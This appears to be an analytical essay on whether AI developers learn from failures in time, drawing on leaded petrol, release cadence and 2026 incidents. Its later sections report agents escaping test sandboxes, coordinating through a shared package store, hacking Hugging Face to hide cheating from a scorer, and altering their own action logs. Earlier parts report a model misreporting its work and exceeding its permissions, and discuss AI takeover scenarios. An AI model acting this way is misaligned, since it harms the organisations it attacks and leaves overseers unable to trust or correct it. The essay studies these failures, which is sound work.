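The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to separate the different ideas behind the phrase "first critical try". The lack of a second chance makes failure more serious without making it more likely. Carlsmith notes that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison. This is no reason to worry, since the water is almost certainly safe. Similarly, a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano might in principle trigger an eruption that killed everyone, but it could still be extremely unlikely to do so.

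People also sometimes get a complex task right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, for which engineers learned enough in similar but less dangerous conditions. He thinks the real worry about AI is that safe conditions may not be similar enough, perhaps because a misaligned system would hide what researchers wanted to learn. This worry does not follow from the fact that one failure could be fatal, so it needs a separate argument.

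He then asks when AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four situations, which allow different amounts of learning.

**One AI system could take over by itself.** Whether it does then depends on its motives, and people can learn only from weaker systems beforehand. Carlsmith thinks this situation may be avoidable, and that people should try to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. If they succeed, even a very capable system's rebellion would fail, and people could study the failed attempt.

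**Several systems could take over if they coordinated.** This is harder to avoid, because people may need AI systems to defend against AI hackers and to supervise other AI systems. A system that rebelled alone would still fail, which would warn developers. Developers can also test in advance whether systems communicate when they should not, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such tests. But if nobody detected a conspiracy, people could learn from it only if it failed.

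**Many AI systems could disempower humanity without coordinating if they sought power at around the same time.** A war might give them all the same opportunity, or one system's rebellion might encourage the others. Cutting off communication between them would not prevent this. People could learn from the first failure but might not have time to apply the lesson before the next one.

**Many systems could do the same over a long period.** This gives people the most opportunity to learn. If one system escapes in January and an unrelated one in July, people have six months to contain the first and strengthen their defences. They lose control only if they repeatedly fail to notice, contain or correct such escapes.

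Barak's expectations fit the last situation best, while much of the fear about a first critical try comes from the first situation. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when a critical try is happening, and that surviving one would not rule out further critical tries with more powerful systems.

Yudkowsky is not reassured by plans in which many AI systems keep each other in check, which his 2026 essay compares to France's preparations for the Second World War. France built the Maginot Line fortifications, reformed its army and planned for several kinds of invasion, but together these were one attempt, because after its defeat in 1940 it could not go back and build the line differently. A world of competing AI systems would likewise offer many small chances to learn, but the whole arrangement could fail only once. This is true, but the comparison does not show how much people could learn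 from the small chances or how likely the whole arrangement would be to fail.

### How much has to transfer

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay made that objection. They agreed that there would be a first critical try and that people could learn something beforehand. They disagreed about how much of that learning would still apply, and they did not think the essay had offered a way to estimate this.

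In the clearest statement of the alternative view, alignment researcher Sam Marks says he thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones in the ways that matter. He expects this process to repeat a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or people can hand the problem over to AI systems that will deal with it properly. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied the value of experiments, and that what matters is whether people learn enough.

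A rough calculation shows why it matters whether later conditions resemble those of earlier tests. Suppose a developer's methods fail 1 per cent of the time when the conditions are similar and 50 per cent of the time when they differ in some important way. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the conditions are similar, the overall risk of failure is about 3.5 per cent. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the risk is about 25 per cent. Much more testing on weak systems might reduce the 1 per cent failure rate to 0.1 per cent, but with a 95 per cent chance of similar conditions, the overall risk would fall only to about 2.6 per cent, because most of it comes from the chance that the conditions differ.

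Analogies cannot establish how likely lessons from weaker AI systems are to hold for powerful ones. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research once pointed out to Yudkowsky that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The Mars Observer, however, failed in space. A change of conditions can therefore be harmless or fatal, but we can't tell from these examples which kind of change the move to a powerful AI system resembles. The choice of examples can also mislead. Barak complained that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft, but not the many reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely.

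Yudkowsky considers it obvious that moving to superintelligence is a much larger change than moving from a test chamber to space, partly because NASA understood space far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model. That gives some reason to expect lessons to carry over less well, but it does not mean that almost none will. Developers can at least measure how well lessons carry over between existing models.

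### Results from successive models

Anthropic openly relies on such transfer. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an assessment of the current models. One limitation the report lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

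That summer, Anthropic also changed its overall judgement of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, rated the risk as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same rating for the next generation in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

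So failures made the company more careful about later models, as the loop requires, and they suggest that its earlier rating was too confident. But such broad ratings cannot show whether the models became better or worse, and the detailed results are mixed. In long test conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. These tests mostly concern misuse by people, which is a different problem from a model with its own aims.

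OpenAI tested transfer more directly. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built an evaluation to check whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The company called Astra its most aligned model.

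*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, questioned this result. In the test, researchers took hard hacking problems and hid a second "flag" (the text that proves a problem has been solved) in the software surrounding the task. A model that recognises such a trap may avoid it and still overreach elsewhere. Transformer raised the same worry about Astra, which was remarkably good at recognising evaluations. The sample size also matters because, by the rule of three, no failures in 300 attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent.

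The next update did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standard. The launch had been planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, citing an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without permission, at times using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

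GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, showing less of what OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and continuing to work when faced with an obstacle. That trade-off may explain why the earlier improvement did not last. Training a model to persist can also teach it to get round restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did earlier in the year. A developer then has to solve the problem again each time it makes its models more persistent.

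The case is evidence against assuming that fixes carry over automatically, even between neighbouring models. It also supports Barak's view, because tests revealed the harmful tendencies and OpenAI acted on them before the public release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that the company would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

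OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the previous update, GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the company's tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. One of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1 therefore seems to have persisted in a milder form. Mowshowitz thought that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading, and the challenge to become harder, as models improve.

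Scores from successive models are also only as good as the tests behind them. According to Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has said that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, criticised both companies for habitually drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of misbehaviour in mundane tasks. Such counts help predict how a model will handle similar tasks, but they are much less informative about what it would do with an opportunity that none of those tasks contained.

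Developers could better measure whether lessons carry over to new models if they kept a list of every failure they had corrected and tested each new model on all of them, using fresh versions of the tests. Suppose 45 of 50 corrections still hold in the next model. If later models lose corrections at the same rate and nobody repairs them, only about 30 of the 50 will hold after five generations. A developer that published such figures would show how quickly its corrections stop working, and whether more of them fail after larger jumps in capability. But all these models would still be too weak to take control, so even a perfect record could not measure what happens when a system becomes able to, which is the change Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

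## Delayed harm and the time between models

The argument's sixth premise is that the lessons arrive before the next large step in capability. A correction that came too late would be of little use, even if it held in every later model. In the booking example, the evidence arrived within weeks, but some harms take years to appear, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime.

Three delays add up before anyone corrects a delayed harm. The harm takes time to appear, which is its latency. Someone then has to trace it to its cause. If people have come to depend on the system by then, they also need time to change it or stop using it.

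### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped car engines from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923.

Doctors had long known that lead was a poison. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning after an accident at a New Jersey plant, and in May 1925 the producer of the lead additive for petrol suspended sales while the US Surgeon General held a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. A committee then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good reason for a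 ban, and sales resumed. The committee had also warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those it could study in a few months.

The committee had looked for illness in adults, but the most widespread harm was a loss of intelligence in children that was too small for a doctor to diagnose in any one child. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their milk teeth with 100 who had little. The average IQ was 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. Critics disputed the result for years, but later studies supported it.

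The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Needleman's study came 56 years after the first sale, the American ban came 17 years after the study, and ending sales for cars worldwide took 98 years. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as children.

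Very little of this delay was latency, since a child who breathes in lead at two may do worse in tests at seven. Most of it was the time taken to trace the harm to lead. For decades, the lead and car industries paid for most of the research, and it was hard to find an unexposed group for comparison because everyone was exposed. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that the lead levels doctors regarded as normal were about a hundred times the natural ones.

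The American reductions also began before Needleman published, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Without that coincidence, the delay would probably have been longer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In 1923, a ban on leaded petrol would have cost little, but nobody could show what the petrol would do to children. By 1979 there was good evidence of the harm, but refineries and a generation of engines depended on lead.

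To deal with this problem, Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, which is close to the advice to keep a release reversible. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

The dilemma is worse when harm appears slowly and people become dependent quickly. It was mostly avoided with RotaShield, because the harm appeared within days of a dose and doctors could stop using the vaccine. Chatbots fall somewhere between RotaShield and lead. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. It permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT only in February 2026. Half a year is very short compared with the history of lead, but this was one model with a ready replacement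 from the same company. A hospital that had stopped training people to do a job without AI would need much longer to stop relying on it.

### How many models come first

If a harm takes time L to appear and developers release a new model every T, they will release about L/T successors before anyone can see the harm from the first model.

For a rough value of T, consider the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests of language models. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it, found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models led it between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. If a harm takes three years, or 156 weeks, to appear, then

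L/T = 156/7 ≈ 22.

This counts changes of leader across all companies, not any one company's releases. Some changes were tiny, because Epoch counted any increase in the score.

Epoch's list of release dates shows how often individual companies release new models. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in 37 weeks, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in between, or about nine weeks per release. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 53 weeks and five releases. At those rates, OpenAI would release about 17 successors in three years and Anthropic about 15, not counting smaller or specialised models.

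However, the premise concerns large steps, and 15 updates may amount to only a few of those. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scored about 9 points higher than GPT-5 and 29 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out only 17 months before GPT-5.5. Three years is therefore probably long enough for more than one large step at any company.

A long latency also means much of the harm is already done when the first case appears. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people a month a habit that will damage their work three years later. When the first person notices the damage, 360,000 people have the habit. If researchers then take a year to find the cause and the developer takes another year to change the product, the total rises to 600,000. The developer then has to wait three more years to see whether the change worked.

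By that time, a typical user will have talked to a dozen or more models, and researchers may be unable to tell which of them caused the harm. This matters less if the cause is something all the models share, such as a tendency to agree with the user, because a late lesson is then still useful. Needleman's 1979 results, for example, applied to the petrol then on sale because tetraethyl lead was the same substance it had been in 1923. Late lessons are least useful when the harm came from a feature that later models no longer have, or when those models have become dangerous in some new way.

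### Harm without a faulty release

Some researchers fear slow harms that nobody could trace to a particular model. Christiano described one in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI systems by trial and error, which requires a measure of success, so the systems become good at whatever people can easily measure. For example, it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has helped them find out the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than all the crimes committed.

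Christiano expects this to make the world richer and most people better off at first. When a measure starts to go wrong, people correct it. If a city finds that its AI system has reduced reported crime by discouraging victims from coming forward, the city can add a survey of victims. But the system then has a reason to influence the survey too. Each correction works for a while and gives the next system a harder measure to satisfy, until the systems are better at producing good figures than people are at recognizing when those figures are misleading. Even late in the process, Christiano expects well-informed people to disagree about whether things are going well.

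The economist Robin Hanson replied that people have always employed agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and managers. Economists have studied these arrangements closely, and he saw nothing in their work to suggest that an employer's losses grow without limit as the agent gets smarter. That is a reason to doubt that disaster is the natural result. But most of those studies assume that the employer or a court can eventually judge the outcome, and Christiano's scenario begins when people lose that ability.

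*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, describes how people could lose influence even if AI systems don't pursue the wrong measure. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of this work more cheaply, that need disappears, and people lose much of their influence. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and often give less weight to their wishes.

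The losses could reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff with AI gains an advantage, so its competitors follow. The companies then have more money to influence the government, while their former employees have less. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it, and none is a malfunction that a developer could fix in the next model.

Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user wanted. At least some people would want to keep their power, and their AI systems could warn them and help them keep it. This is a strong objection to the idea that everyone would lose power without noticing. It is weaker against the part about competition, since an honest AI adviser might correctly tell each company that it would go bankrupt if it alone kept its human staff. It also leaves open how many people would keep their power.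 If only a few owners of AI systems kept theirs, that would be consistent with Greenblatt's reasoning, but nearly everyone would still be disempowered.

Another possible reply is that people can keep their influence after they stop working, since governments listen closely to pensioners because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and no country has yet tested whether voting rights would last if it no longer depended on anyone's work.

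Both accounts are arguments about mechanisms and give no measured rates, so there is no value of L to put into the calculation. Kulveit and his co-authors propose watching indicators such as the share of income that goes to human labour. That signal would be slow, and it would be ambiguous because the share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What researchers have measured among users

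Harms to individual users are easier to study. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran the largest experiment on emotional reliance, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

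People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Voice users initially seemed better off than those who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may talk more, so the link with heavy use does not show that the chatbot made anyone lonely. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

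OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The figure is based on signs in conversations and does not show how many of these people came to harm.

The evidence about learning is firmer. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics over several sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam they took without it. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice than students without a chatbot, and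 about the same in the exam.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found something similar among programmers. Fifty-two programmers learned an unfamiliar library, half with an AI assistant and half without. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the group without it averaged 67 per cent.

In both experiments, people failed to acquire a new skill. The best-known evidence that people lose a skill they already have comes from medicine, and involves an image-recognition system rather than a chatbot. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The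 study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

These results are encouraging for the feedback loop in one respect. Bastani and colleagues found a harm within one school term, without waiting to see whether the students failed at university, and identified a design that mostly avoided it. A short experiment can give early warning, much as a blood test shows lead exposure long before it affects a child's schooling.

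A four-week trial cannot show what happens after three years of daily use, and even short trials quickly become outdated. Fang and colleagues published their results in March 2025, and less than five months later OpenAI replaced the model they had studied.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Most of these delays depend on how people learn, age and organise themselves, so they will not shorten just because models improve faster, but the time between models can shorten. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside examination of whether that has started to happen. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

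According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers were still in charge and used the models mainly as assistants. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It adds that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the tests had clear right answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

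If the central estimate is right and the pace holds, the three years before a harm appears will contain almost six years of progress at the old rate. This is equally bad for premise six whether developers release models twice as often, so that the 22 successors become about 45, or release the same number with larger steps between them.

Public releases may also understate how fast the models change. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. That is roughly one every five or six weeks.

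Even when harm is immediate, recognising the danger can take longer than the time between models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Although METR had unusually good access to the evidence, it published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

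Christiano now worries about much faster events than he described in 2019. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warned in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. Many people are sceptical of such short forecasts. If he is right, though, any harm that takes three years to appear will come long after the most important decisions have been made.

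### Six weeks and fourteen days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

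The company presented the six-week delay as a precaution, whereas developers' earlier pauses had followed incidents. According to Scripps News, it was using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build systems that protect model weights from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said the delay had also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

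Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the pre-training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most progress does too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expected the 14-day wait to matter more. He estimated that if Anthropic kept it up throughout, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

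In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The gain from a longer wait is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates do not independently confirm Lifland's, since they come from his group's model of AI progress. Lifland also stressed how uncertain his figures were.

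As in the example of the developer deciding whether to release an irreversible system, a wait is useful only if somebody learns or does something useful during it. Two weeks is enough to notice a failure as crude as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which users spotted within days, or to run a set of alignment tests on a new model before it helps to build its successor. Six weeks is enough to repair known security weaknesses. Ninety days would just about cover the 13 weeks that the developers in the earlier example needed to notice, diagnose and correct an ordinary failure. It would also be long enough for a four-week trial with users, if the researchers had recruited them in advance.

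None of this comes close to a latency of years. Assuming that a wait adds its full length to the time between models overstates the delay, because research continues during the wait.

| Wait for each model | Time between models | Successors in three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7 weeks | 22 |
| 14 days | 9 weeks | 17 |
| 60 days | 15.6 weeks | 10 |
| 90 days | 19.9 weeks | 8 |

The 14-day rule also restricts only what Anthropic's researchers do with a new model. It does not require the company to delay releasing the model to customers, so it gives no extra time to study harms to users. Amodei designed the rule for a different purpose, to stop AI systems from improving each other too fast for people to follow. Slow harms therefore need some other remedy.

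Critics think the steps are too small even for their intended purpose. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude might lead to a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, since it could let authoritarian states get ahead and would hold back AI's benefits. They agree that people need more time to learn, but the amounts of time they favor differ by something like a factor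 of ten or more.

### Faster diagnosis

Amodei also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending people against dangerous AI. If AI, which shortens the time between models, also shortened the time needed to trace and correct a harm, developers might still learn from the harm in time for the next model.

This is plausible for tracing. Leaded petrol might have been withdrawn much sooner if somebody in 1930 had been able to compare millions of school and medical records. AI systems can also read far more conversations than people can and look for patterns that nobody thought to search for. Chen and colleagues have already shown that their agents can quickly find training that corrects a well-defined failure.

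But faster analysis cannot shorten the time a harm takes to appear, and it helps less if new models also come out faster. Suppose a harm takes three years to appear, four to trace and three to correct. With a new model every seven weeks, the developer releases about 74 successors before the correction is complete. Now suppose AI cuts the tracing to six months but also halves the time between models. The whole process then takes six and a half years instead of ten, but the developer releases about 97 successors in that time.

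Something similar seems to happen in AI research. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the models improved 1.9 times as fast. The two figures measure different things, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Still, one part of a process often speeds up far more than the whole.

Companies have records of what users say to chatbots, but they rarely know whether a user later lost a job, a friend or a skill. Linking chat records to these outcomes would require users' consent and careful protection of their privacy. As with lead, it may soon be difficult to find people who have not been exposed to chatbots.

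A developer could deal with part of this problem before any harm appears. When it introduces a feature such as a more engaging voice, it could offer the feature to a random half of a group of volunteers immediately and to the rest a year later, and follow both halves for several years. It could measure early signs such as reliance or exam results, although only the long-term outcomes would show whether those signs predict lasting harm. The model in the study would be obsolete by the end, but the findings would still apply to any successors that used the same voice.

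## Whether developers and governments act on what they learn

Even an early lesson helps only if somebody acts on it, which is the argument's seventh premise. Events in 2026 were an unusually good test of that premise. AI agents from at least four companies entered computer systems without permission, and the companies published enough dates for outsiders to work out who knew what and when.

### Ten weeks of signs at OpenAI

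The attack on Hugging Face took three days in July, but the first signs appeared in May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task it could not complete, because the files it needed were on the internet and it had no internet access. It tried and failed to break into an internal store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

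Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test. They decided to let the test continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

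The next day, agents found another flaw in the same kind of store and another way to leave messages there. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, after another alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

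OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in nine days after the break-in began, and told the public a day later. But the announcement came 70 days after the first note on the message board, and staff had let the test continue on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in began.

OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In early July, its incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using it almost six weeks earlier. People had noticed the failure, but what they knew did not reach those who could have stopped the tests.

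*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, describes something worse than an ordinary breakdown in communication. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters had seen the messages.

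Waiting also made the models worse. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that models sometimes received a reward after getting round a missing or broken tool, which taught them to do it again.

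### A correction that lasted one day

OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July closed particular routes, but the agents had found new ones by 8 July. Similarly, on 19 July, agents based on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Closing a route is worth doing, but it doesn't change a model's tendency to look for others.

To change that, a developer has to know what the model was trying to do, and OpenAI's first explanation was probably incomplete. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work at OpenAI's request and reached a different conclusion. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that the agents could already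 produce an answer to any task within hours of finding each other on the message board. They concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions.

The two explanations call for different corrections. Keeping the answers somewhere safer would stop a model from stealing them, but it would not stop a model that already has an answer from hiding how it got it. This is a good reason to let outsiders check a developer's diagnosis. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, so their study could not cover the two months in which the agents' habits developed.

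### The account published on 20 July

OpenAI published its account of learning successfully from the long-running model on the same day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack does not show that the account was false, since that model may well have behaved better after OpenAI's corrections. The timing is not a sign of bad faith, because companies prepare such publications in advance and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only that day.

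A lesson learned in one part of a company may not protect another. A day after describing the safeguards it had built for the long-running model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left them off during the hacking test. It later ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the agents' records, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

OpenAI left the safeguards off because the test was supposed to measure the models' full hacking ability, and a safeguard that blocks hacking would make a model look weaker than it is. But a monitor that only watches and alerts a person when an agent leaves its test environment would hardly affect the score.

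The blogger thezvi responded to the 20 July account in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what went wrong, but complained of "a missing mood". He wrote that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only to the extent that the problem interferes with the products they plan to release.

### What the other developers found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all such tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered the systems of a real organisation. Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, had mistakenly left internet access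 open, although Claude's instructions stated that there was none. Anthropic informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company, also because of a mistaken setting in a test by Irregular. Google announced on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies in May. The announcement followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of tests that contained a fourth case, from January (The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

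California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

| Case | Happened | Developer noticed | Public learned | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August or September | 9 September | 221 to 251 days |
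| Anthropic, first three cases | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | Up to 91–120 days |
| Google, three companies | May | Unclear | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
| OpenAI, Australian websites | June | Unclear | By 16 November | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | 5 days or less |

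Where both dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer noticed. In Anthropic's earliest April case, at least about three months passed before anyone found the intrusion, and the public learned of it six days later. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion themselves. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion into its systems, which is probably the main reason that case came to light so much faster.

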